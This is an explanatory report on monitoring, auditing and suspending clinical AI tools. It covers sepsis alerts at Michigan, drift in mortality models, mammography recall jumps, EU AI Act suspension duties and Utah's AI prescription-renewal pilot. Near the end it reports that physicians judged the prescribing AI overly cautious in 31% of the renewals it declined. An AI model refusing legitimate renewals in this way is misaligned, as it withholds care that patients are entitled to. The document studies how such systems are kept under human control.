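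The minimum sensitivity of 65% in the sepsis example matches the pooled sensitivity of standard early warning scores, which nurses and doctors can calculate without machine learning. Afdideh and colleagues therefore tied the limit to care without the tool, as the keep-or-suspend calculation does. They also send a version for clinical review if its sensitivity drops more than 1.5 percentage points below the original. One version went to review after its sensitivity fell from 72.3% to 70.2%, but when the researchers resampled their 4,067 test patients, only 59% of the samples led to the same decision. A hospital with 69 cases could not apply a tolerance that small.

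The input alarm, by contrast, is too hard to trigger. Even when the researchers switched to patients from a different hospital, an average of only 54% of the inputs shifted in batches of 1,000 patients, below the 90% needed to set off the alarm. In the sepsis tests, the alarm sounded only after the researchers had drastically distorted or corrupted the data.

For a second model, which outlines brain tumours, the alarm went off if the average score for overlap with the correct outline dropped at all from the previous batch of scans. A fall from 0.748 to 0.745 triggered it, although scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Such a rule would trigger an alarm for roughly every second batch even if nothing were wrong. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their limits as illustrative and say that real ones should come from a formal risk analysis.

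#### A complete rule from a trial

The athletes' trial has fewer numbers but a more complete rule. Its organisers must immediately stop enrolling participants and delivering sessions after two of the most serious safety alerts, a suicide attempt, a death by suicide or certain psychiatric admissions. Only the university's ethics board can approve a restart. The events are so grave and rare that the rule needs no minimum number of cases. The same approach could suit hospital chatbots that talk to patients in distress, but it wouldn't work for a tool expected to miss two cases a month.

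### Legal duties to suspend

The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals to suspend some tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must monitor it as the instructions for use describe. If the organisation has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Under EU product-safety law, a product presents a risk if it could harm health or safety more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

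The Act gives no figure for when a hospital has reason to act, so the hospital's own criteria would probably help to show when it did. Those criteria could also count against a hospital that breached its own limit and kept using the tool. After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the provider first and then the importer or distributor, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *article 26*.

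The suspension duty covers tools used as instructed. A hospital that ran children's scans through an adult tool would break a separate duty to follow the instructions. The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt and colleagues take this to mean that overseers must have the authority and the technical means to deactivate the system. Fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

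Dennstädt and colleagues, writing in June 2026, expected these duties to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published the following month, amended the Act and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in medical devices, which includes most diagnostic tools. For the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients, the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027.

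In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) similarly recommends that organisations have mechanisms for overriding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The people responsible for doing this should understand that it is their job. The framework is voluntary, and it too leaves organisations to set the limits.

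## What has happened when tools degraded or were switched off?

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained that an AI tool was sending too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off. This is probably the best-known suspension of a clinical AI tool, and no audit prompted it.

### Sepsis alerts in Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model alerts staff to patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

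COVID-19 changed both the patients and the number of sepsis alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The model alerted on 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. Some of that rise came from a 35% fall in patient numbers as hospitals cancelled planned operations. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen to 14% with no extra alerts. But the daily number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363.

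Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The invented hospital's audit of 69 cases would have taken three and a half months.

It is less clear than accounts usually suggest that the model had become less accurate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched. Neither group mentions a suspension criterion set in advance.

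Finlayson and colleagues also write that the hospital's AI committee decommissioned the model. However, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan was using the original model's alerts again before it moved to Epic's second version in November 2024. They don't say when the alerts came back or what evidence supported the decision to restore them.

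The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 Michigan hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The area under the curve was 0.63, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%. In 1,000 stays, about 70 patients would develop sepsis, and the model would miss 47 of them while raising about 160 false alarms. Requiring a minimum sensitivity on the hospital's own patients could have stopped the tool's use before the pandemic.

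Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the gap to definitions, because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it probably scored well partly by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* puts the model's reported success at identifying high-risk patients at 87%, but at 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which used data from two county emergency departments, concludes that a random alert would have had similar specificity.

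#### What replaced it

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and it beat the original at every site. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at a hospital in Cleveland.

At Michigan, the new version had a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of only 13%. The original had a sensitivity of 33% at the same specificity, though the two studies covered different years and selected patients differently. The new version can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that began in that hour with no count available. Counting those cases as misses would lower the sensitivity to about 42%.

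As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that competing tools are also arriving, including an FDA-cleared one from Bayesian Health.

### Missing prompts at Penn Medicine

Michigan's tool began sending more alerts, and nurses noticed within weeks. Penn Medicine's tool, Conversation Connect, began sending fewer prompts. It estimates the chance that an outpatient with cancer will die within 180 days, using 159 items from the previous six months of the patient's record. Since January 2019, it has prompted oncologists to consider discussing a patient's wishes for future care when the risk is at least 10%.

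During the pandemic, many appointments moved to phone or video and patients had fewer blood tests. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments. The share with no recent blood tests rose from 17.7% before the pandemic to 24.1% in the second half of 2020. The mortality model gave these appointments an average risk of 1.5%, against 14.0% for the rest. Patients who don't need blood tests are often healthier, but in 2020 some sick patients had probably stayed at home.

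The tool classed 28.2% of appointments as high-risk, down from 34.7%, although overall mortality was similar. Its false negative rate, the share of cases ending in death that it failed to flag, rose from 41.0% to 57.5%.

Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that the algorithm got 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. That figure seems to be the 6.5-point drop in appointments flagged as high-risk, rounded up. It measures how often the tool flagged appointments and is weak evidence of how often it was right. Performance worsened much more on missed deaths, which rose by 16.5 points.

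The abstract of *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) reports that overall discrimination, meaning how well the model ranks patients by risk, did not markedly decline. A slight drop in many scores can leave the ranking almost unchanged while moving more of the patients who later die below the 10% risk threshold. A hospital that tracked only the area under the curve, which measures discrimination, could therefore have missed the problem.

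A routine check revealed the decline, according to Scientific American, and Parikh said that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Oncologists could hardly have reported these failures, because they would not have known that a prompt was missing.

The published abstract still describes the tool as in clinical use and recommends careful attention to retraining. It mentions no suspension and no performance limit that would have triggered one. Keeping the tool on was probably right, because even after the decline it flagged more than 40% of the cases that ended in death, and an unnecessary prompt to discuss a patient's wishes does little harm.

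### Mammograms after a software upgrade

The Royal College of Radiologists' example of a tripled recall rate appears to involve Mia, which reads mammograms and recommends which women to recall. Researchers ran it on 55,916 examinations from a Scottish screening service from 2016 to 2019. Its output affected no patients, so there was no tool in clinical use to withdraw.

Mia had two separate problems. At the vendor's standard threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, which explains the "nearly half" in the Royal College's account. The vendor then set a threshold for the site, and the researchers plotted each mammography machine's monthly recall rate. On four machines, the rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%. Image metadata showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade to the machine's software. Mia hadn't changed, and the human readers did no worse after the upgrade.

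The vendor responded with separate thresholds for images taken before and after the upgrade. Mia's overall recall rate fell to 13.0%, still more than twice the first human reader's 5.4%, but Mia would also have found 277 of 303 cancers, compared with the reader's 261.

Recalibration needs confirmed cancers. The vendor used 200, then needed 35 more because too few of the 200 came from after the upgrade. The service was finding about 150 cancers a year at screening, and at that rate a service would take about 16 months to collect 200 new ones. In the meantime, it would need a plan for reading without the AI or with a provisional threshold.

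The researchers do not describe any limit set in advance. Setting one would have been easy, because a threefold jump in the recall rate is far outside normal variation.

Running a tool in shadow mode, where it doesn't influence care, can catch this kind of fault before launch. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI ran this way at 12 NHS sites. A shift in the data across the 9,266 cases required a new threshold.

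### A slow decline at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a risk score called CAN to pick out veterans likely to be hospitalised or die. Parikh, who also led the Penn study, told HMP Global Learning Network that the score's positive predictive value fell 4% over five years. Because the score covers a national health system, that fall meant about 18,000 more false positives by 2021. Among high-risk veterans receiving palliative care, the false positive rate rose from 61% to 69%.

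Nurses and oncologists would not notice a change of less than a point a year. A health system of this size has more than enough cases to detect it statistically, provided that someone keeps comparing the score's current performance with its original performance. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* made this comparison retrospectively, using scores from 2016 to 2020 and separating the years before the pandemic from those after it began. A decline that spans both periods therefore need not be due entirely to the pandemic.

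### Withdrawals for other reasons

Hospitals also drop working tools that they no longer need. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes ten deployments, two retirements and one cancelled launch at UW Health in Wisconsin. It uses "retirement" only for tools the hospital no longer needs, and expressly excludes removal for errors or poor performance. One retired model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As the department got busier, managers raised the normal staffing level and no longer needed the prediction.

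The cancelled tool performed poorly in testing and never reached patients. Liao and colleagues report no case in which UW Health removed a tool from use because its performance had declined. They cite the retirements and upgrades as proof that their monitoring works, but a hospital that failed to notice declining tools would also report no such removals.

Executives gave more varied reasons in *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review). The table combines some of their examples with the Michigan and Wisconsin cases and Mount Sinai's pause of its reply-drafting tool.

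| Type of reason | Tool | What happened | In use at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Michigan's sepsis alerts | Too many alerts | Yes |
| Performance | UW Health's cancelled tool | Poor results in testing | No |
| Performance | Mount Sinai's reply drafts | Doctors had to rewrite too much | Yes |
| Performance and low use | Baptist Health's virtual care navigator | Unsuitable advice and fewer than 100 users a month | Yes |
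| No longer needed | UW Health's emergency department forecast | Higher staffing made it redundant | Yes |
| Complexity | FMOL Health's billing tool | Harder to install than promised | No |
| Privacy and security | City of Hope's documentation tool | Replaced with an in-house system | Yes |
| Rival product | MUSC Health's planned tool for denied claims | Epic's version was ready sooner | No |

Baptist Health's navigator, meant to direct patients to the right kind of care, suggested urgent or emergency care in 90% of cases when better options existed. This was a clinical failure, though it erred on the side of caution, and low use limited the error to fewer than 90 patients a month. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) lists the navigator, along with Renown's AI cameras for preventing falls, among tools that patients ignored or that Epic made redundant. Someone counting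 withdrawals by headline reason could easily miss the bad advice.

Money and complexity are still the main reasons for switching tools off in 2026. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Tech investments health systems are scrutinizing in 2026*, an executive at Reid Health in Indiana said its add-on tools "did not fail" but took too much effort to support. John Muir Health in California kept pilots that had poor adoption and disappointing outcomes in 2025 because the vendors were still improving the products. That may be sensible for a pilot, but a criterion fixed in advance is supposed to restrain this kind of reasoning. Montefiore's chief data officer said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* that hospitals are "really good at addition" and "really bad at subtraction".

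### Manufacturers' recalls

Manufacturers can also recall devices. In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls among the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. These recalls involved 60 devices (about 6%), an average of three each. The FDA has authorised many more devices since, so the current totals are higher. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

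These recall figures are a poor guide to how often AI tools get worse. In the US, a recall can be a correction, such as a software patch, made while the hospital keeps using the device. The FDA's list also includes whole scanners with an AI component, which may be recalled for faults unrelated to the AI. Conversely, a tool can get worse at one hospital because of a new scanner there, without giving the manufacturer a reason for a recall. Recalls also cover only products regulated as medical devices, which generally excludes models that hospitals build for themselves and software that drafts notes.

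A hospital still has to match each recall notice to the software versions in its own inventory.

### Care once the tool is gone

Hospitals can come to depend on even a weak tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to compare both versions of the Epic model silently, but the four health systems relied on the alerts for care and couldn't turn them off. After the switch to the new version, the old one kept running in the background, which let the researchers compare the two on the same patients.

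Clinicians may also get worse at working without AI. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected polyps on the video. For colonoscopies done without AI, the researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in the three months before the introduction with the rate in the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

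| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, examinations without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, examinations with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to trainees never having learned to work without help.

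Detection without AI may have fallen because the doctors had got used to letting the software search for them. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of the same length, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or the centres may have been seeing patients with fewer adenomas. Detection with AI was also lower than it had been before the AI arrived (last row of the table), which loss of unaided skill can't easily explain if the software works.

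The study also differs somewhat from a suspension because the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. A doctor who knows the software will be back tomorrow may behave differently from one who has lost it for months. Three months is too short to show whether skills would keep falling, and the study didn't test whether they recover once the AI is gone.

Even so, an effect this large would matter a lot to the decision to suspend. If the invented hospital's radiologists declined by about a fifth, as the Polish rate did, they would find about 13 of 20 pneumothoraces without the tool, down from 17 before launch. With the degraded tool, at 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, they still find 18. Under the hospital's weights, keeping the tool would then score 23 against 10, which favours keeping it, whereas the old baseline gave 5 against 10, which favoured suspension. Reading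 a chest X-ray is a different skill from searching a bowel on live video, so the hospital shouldn't use the Polish figure. It could measure its own by having radiologists read a sample of cases without the tool every few months.

### Failures that nobody publishes

The published cases come from a small group of researchers. Karandeep Singh, then at Michigan, co-wrote all four papers discussed above on its sepsis alerts, and Parikh worked on both the Penn and the Veterans Affairs studies. Hospitals with researchers like these are more likely to find a decline and far more likely to write about it. Parikh told Scientific American that many institutions don't routinely monitor their algorithms. Checking takes time even where the expertise exists. Stanford spent 115 staff hours over eight to ten months auditing two models.

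Some tools fail without anyone withdrawing them. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The alerts were on, but most had little chance of helping anybody. Other hospitals turned theirs off, according to STAT, and few have published when they did so or what happened to their patients afterwards. Liao and colleagues admit that UW Health may have AI that its committee doesn't know about, inside products that vendors don't market as algorithms. If that AI got worse, the hospital might not know it had a tool to suspend.

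The cases can't show how often tools degrade, since nobody knows how many were running or how many degraded without anyone noticing. They also provide very little evidence about whether suspension criteria work. A fair test would compare how long hospitals with and without written criteria kept failing tools in use. In Michigan, the researchers counted the alerts but didn't measure whether patients with sepsis did better or worse while the alerts were off.

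## How do the three kinds of control depend on each other?

Each control at the invented hospital relies on what another produces. When a radiologist rejects a flag at sign-off, she adds an entry to the log. The concordance audit counts those entries and compares her reports with the tool's outputs. To apply the suspension criterion, the hospital checks the audit's figures against a limit. If it then suspends the tool, patients depend on how well the radiologists read images without it.

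Weak corrective control can also undermine the earlier controls. If the department can't cope without the tool, managers will be slow to act on poor audit results, and radiologists who see that their rejections change nothing have little reason to record them. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports on a discussion of this at the European Congress of Radiology. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, described a pilot project that lets radiologists reject AI findings inside the image archive, and stressed that somebody has to check what they reject. Some in the audience worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them. A radiologist with that worry might correct her report without logging the disagreement. That would protect her patient, but the audit would miss the case.

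### How a decline can stay hidden

Suppose the specificity of the pneumothorax tool falls from 95% to 90%, so that false flags rise from 49 to 98 a month. The number of rejections in the log depends on the radiologists as well as the software:

logged rejections = false flags × share of false flags that clinicians reject

At launch they reject 90% of false flags. The table shows the results after the decline if they still reject 90%, and if they reject only half. In every column they report all 18 correctly flagged pneumothoraces and one of the two that the tool misses.

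| Per month | At launch | After the decline, rejecting 90% | After the decline, rejecting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags | 49 | 98 | 98 |
| Logged rejections | 44 | 88 | 49 |
| False findings in reports | 5 | 10 | 49 |
| Concordance | 95.5% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Share of flags that reports confirm | 34% | 24% | 58% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 16% | 16% |

If the radiologists stay careful, rejections double, which would trigger an alarm under almost any sensible limit. If they don't, rejections rise by only five, within normal monthly variation, and concordance hardly changes. The second case is much worse for patients. By the hospital's weights, the benefit of the tool's two extra diagnoses scores 10 in both cases, while the harm from false findings scores 10 when radiologists are careful and 49 when they aren't.

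Radiologists might become less careful just as the software got worse, because twice as many false flags take twice as long to check properly, and a department already short of time may not be able to check them all. But the increase in wrong flags might instead make radiologists more suspicious of the software.

The hospital still has one clue that doesn't depend on careful sign-off, because the total number of flags rises from 67 to 116 whether the radiologists are careful or careless. If they are careful, reported pneumothoraces rise only from 24 to 29, so the extra flags look like a fault in the tool. If they are careless, reported pneumothoraces rise from 24 to 68, which is harder to interpret because an influx of sick patients would also raise both flags and diagnoses. Someone who hasn't seen the tool's outputs could re-read 20 of the flagged radiographs in about an hour, which would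 probably show which explanation is right.

Extra misses are harder to spot, because the audit can't count a miss that nobody finds. The hospital's main suspension criterion, 12 or more misses among 69 confirmed pneumothoraces, had a 75% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity to 80%. That calculation assumed that every pneumothorax is eventually found. If the radiologists find only half of those the tool misses, then in a typical month after the decline the tool flags 16 pneumothoraces, the radiologists find two more, and nobody finds the other two. The audit records two misses in 18 cases, or 11%, and the chance of reaching 12 in 69 drops to about 8%.

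Lowering the limit to eight misses, to allow for the cases nobody finds, would raise the chance of detecting the decline to about 51% while keeping false alarms at 3%. But this works only if the radiologists keep finding half of the cases the AI misses. If they found one in four, the audit would record one miss in 17 cases, compared with one in 19 at launch, and the decline would barely show in the figures.

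### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the failure rates of several controls gives the share of errors that escape all of them only if the controls fail independently. The tool misses 10% of pneumothoraces, and radiologists working alone miss 15%. If an audit overlooked 10% of the errors that reached reports, and all three failed independently, 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.15%, of pneumothoraces would escape all three. At 20 pneumothoraces a month, that is one patient in nearly three years.

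The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, each rate has to be the rate among cases that have already got past the earlier controls:

share that escapes = share the tool misses × share of those the radiologists miss × share of those the audit misses

For the invented hospital, this is 0.10 × 0.50 × 1.00, or 5%, which is one patient a month. The radiologists' miss rate is 50% instead of 15% partly because a faint pneumothorax is hard for both software and people to detect, and partly because a blank result may lead radiologists to search less. The audit's miss rate is 100% because it examines only disagreements between the software and the radiologists.

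Time pressure can also cause more than one control to fail. On an understaffed winter night, a radiologist may skim the images and skip the log, and the hospital may cancel that month's audit meeting for the same reason. If one radiologist at a very small hospital signs the reports, runs the audit and decides on suspension, her blind spots affect all three controls.

AI can affect the judgement of a whole profession at once. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* warns that clinicians who reason within frames set by AI may become more consistent with one another while inheriting the software's biases. Comparing doctors with one another would then reveal little. At the European congress, the radiologist Hugh Harvey suggested that if a whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is at fault, whereas a lone dissenter may point to a problem with that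 radiologist. This rule makes good use of rejections, but it can't detect when the whole department has become less careful.

The hospital can restore some independence between the controls by giving each one a source of information that the others haven't influenced. For sign-off, this can be a first reading recorded before the tool's output appears. For the audit, it can be a blinded re-reading of a sample of cases in which the tool and the report agree, which also reduces the last factor in the formula to less than 100%. Ward records of chest drains are another independent source, because they don't depend on anyone reading the radiograph correctly.

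The hospital can also test sign-off directly. Once a quarter, it could give its radiologists 20 archived radiographs with known false flags, mixed with ordinary ones and kept out of patients' records. If they normally accept 10% of false flags, there is only about a 1% chance that they would accept six or more of the 20. If they had begun to accept half, the chance would be 98%. People tend to be more careful when they know it's a test, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one. Timing each sign-off is easier but less informative. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* points out that a long session can still be a rubber stamp, while an effective review can be quick.

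### Matching controls to risk

A hospital doesn't have the resources to apply every safeguard to every tool. *Balancing Innovation and Control*, which discusses the EU's AI Act, proposes making human oversight proportionate to the potential harm to patients. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) score tools from 1 to 5 on the complexity of the data, the severity of the disease, the complexity of the question and how much the AI does. Imaging triage gets 4 for severity and documentation gets 3. These are illustrative scores that two of the researchers agreed on, but they suggest that drafting notes isn't a trivial risk.

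Which control to spend money on depends more on whether anyone can catch an error before it takes effect, and on how easily the hospital can manage without the tool, than on the error's severity.

| | Triage tool | Detection tool | Note-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an error takes effect | As soon as the queue changes | When the radiologist signs | When someone relies on the note |
| What sign-off can catch | A wrong finding, but not the delay | False flags, and misses if she reads independently | False statements more easily than omissions |
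| Most useful preventive control | A maximum wait for every scan | A first reading before the output appears | Clinicians write the key judgments themselves |
| Most useful audit | Waiting times for confirmed cases that the tool did not flag | Disagreements plus a blinded sample | A sample of notes checked against recordings |
| Effect of suspension | The old queue returns | Radiologists read unaided | Clinicians lose hours of typing time |

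For the triage tool, the hospital should focus on the maximum wait and be fairly quick to suspend the tool, since going back to the old queue is easy. For the detection tool, sign-off can be an effective control and also supplies most of the audit's data, so protecting the independence of the first reading matters most here.

In note-drafting, the preventive control is weak and the corrective one takes a lot of work. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that clinicians may come to see the drafts as good enough and check them less closely, especially if managers expect the software to save time. They also cite research suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a dependable remedy, a less hopeful view than the one Dratsch gave to RSNA. A draft may turn something the doctor only considered into a definite plan,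 leaving a colleague who wasn't in the room to work out what was meant. An audit could usefully collect these colleagues' queries.

Preston and colleagues question whether the software should write whole notes. It could draft only the history and leave the doctor to write the diagnosis and plan. This would save less time, but it would keep software-written text out of the part of the note where a hasty signature does the most damage.

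Correction can also be narrower than suspension. Wang and Wang (2026) report in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* that after a template change in UW Health's note-drafting system, the accuracy of diagnosis coding in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. The hospital's monitoring detected the drop. Staff then redesigned the template, retrained users and changed how they introduced new users to the system, while clinicians kept the tool.

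### Staff and money

Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and is adding 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. If each needed two and a half hours of adjudication a month, as the pneumothorax tool does, all 70 would take about 180 hours a month, or more than one full-time post. After another year at that pace, Inova would have over 210 features and need more than three posts. Many of these features probably don't need expert adjudication, which is a practical reason to rank them by risk.

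Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses of AI and reserves its most thorough checks for the riskier ones. An independent assurance lab tests those tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before launch, makes a recommendation to the governance team and monitors the tools afterwards. Separating the people who test a tool from those who want it removes one reason the controls could fail together. But the work is slow, because staff may have to map the workflow, design the evaluation, run it and set up monitoring for a single tool.

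Both health systems are trying a platform from Signal 1 to reduce that labour. Inova, which helped to develop it, used to keep its inventory in spreadsheets and invent new measures for each tool. Inova's chief data and AI officer estimates that shared sets of measures now cover about 95% of what a typical application needs. This saves a lot of work, but the remaining 5% may include the measures needed to detect a fault peculiar to one tool. A single platform is also a shared cause of failure, because one broken data feed could stop the monitoring of many tools from working at once. Mount Sinai is starting with four very different technologies and will compare the results with its existing process before deciding how far to expand.

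Nobody has a good estimate of the total cost. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported running costs. They add that a dashboard can't give staff the time or authority to fix the problems it shows. Withdrawing a tool also takes work, and after NHS hospitals removed a chest X-ray tool, staff described a logistical burden in a survey, although only 21.4% of those asked responded.

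#### What a small hospital can do

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient records, according to ASTP, the federal office for health technology. Healthcare Dive, using the same data, reports that only half of critical access hospitals did, which are small hospitals at least 35 miles from the next one. Among all hospitals using such tools, 79% said they evaluated or monitored them after launch. That answer could cover anything from a full audit to a glance at the vendor's dashboard, so the figure may be less reassuring than it seems next to the interview studies of radiology departments.

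A small hospital's first difficulty is that it sees too few cases. If it takes 100 chest X-rays a month and two show a pneumothorax, it would need nearly three years to collect 69 pneumothorax cases. Ten such hospitals using the same version of the tool could collect that many together in three and a half months. Assess-AI offers this kind of pooling, and the American College of Radiology wants rural practices to have the same access to it as large ones, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*.

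Expertise is also in short supply. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes a network that the Health AI Partnership launched in 2024 with philanthropic money. Larger institutions support four federally funded community health centres and one community hospital through monthly sessions and individual office hours. Each site chose its own project, and two chose note-drafting tools. An independent evaluation is under way, so it's too early to say whether the sites catch more errors as a result.

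Neighbouring hospitals could also re-read samples of each other's radiographs, which would give a lone radiologist an independent check for a few hours' work a month. But a network can't provide someone on site at night to switch a tool off, so a hospital should probably run only as many tools as its own staff can cover.

### A signature on every output, or a sample?

Whether clinicians should approve every output is now disputed, and Utah is testing the alternative. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets a company's software renew existing prescriptions, excluding controlled drugs, in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards, and after that they review 5% to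 10% a month. The second phase already replaces a preventive control with a detective one, because the patient may have taken the tablets before a physician checks the decision.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Reviewing physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. The company also reports a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. When the AI declined to renew, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time.

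The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, opposes letting the software act alone without independently validated evidence of safety. It argues that agreement with reviewers doesn't establish safety, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Utah's medical licensing board went further in April and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update written after about three months, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, that the disagreements seen so far carried at most minor-to-moderate risk, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

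Critics of universal sign-off doubt that it protects patients as well as its supporters expect. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when the AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it means extra documentation and possible liability if the AI is right. This incentive leads clinicians to accept a larger share of false flags, which also weakens the concordance audit. This is a reason not to rely on sign-off alone, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer without it.

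Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors make a stronger claim in a *JAMA* essay, which Medical Economics covers in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, adding a human made results worse when the AI alone was better than the human alone. They concede that most of the medical evidence comes from simulations, and two of them have financial interests in AI companies. The average also may not apply to every tool, because a weaker reader can still improve on a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. At the invented hospital, the tool alone finds 18 of 20 pneumothoraces and the radiologists alone find 17, but together they find 19, with far fewer false findings than the tool alone.

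Some arithmetic helps to show where the two sides' arguments apply:

clinician time per error stopped = time per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

Suppose an AI approves 1,000 renewals a month and 3% are wrong, matching the share that neither Utah physician approved. If a physician spends two minutes checking each renewal and catches nine errors in ten, stopping each wrong renewal takes about 74 minutes of the physician's time. That seems worthwhile if the drug is a blood thinner, several of which are on Utah's list. If only 0.3% were wrong, it would take over 12 hours, which would be hard to justify for a vitamin supplement on the same list.

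Sampling detects problems more slowly than full review. If the share of wrong renewals doubled from 3% to 6%, reviewers would need about 256 cases to show the increase at the usual statistical error rates. Physicians who check everything would reach that number in about eight days. A 5% to 10% sample would take between two and a half and five months, with 60 wrong renewals going out each month. However, 100 unhurried reviews by someone who hasn't seen the AI's decision may reveal more than 1,000 quick sign-offs made after seeing it. A hospital could combine sampling and full review by sampling low-risk drugs and returning to full review as soon as the sample looks worse.

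The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a similar compromise proposed by a scholar named Price. Under it, clinicians would have clear, limited duties for now, and AI that regulators have evaluated would eventually work without constant oversight. Price has in mind places with few doctors, where the realistic alternative to an unsupervised tool may be no care.

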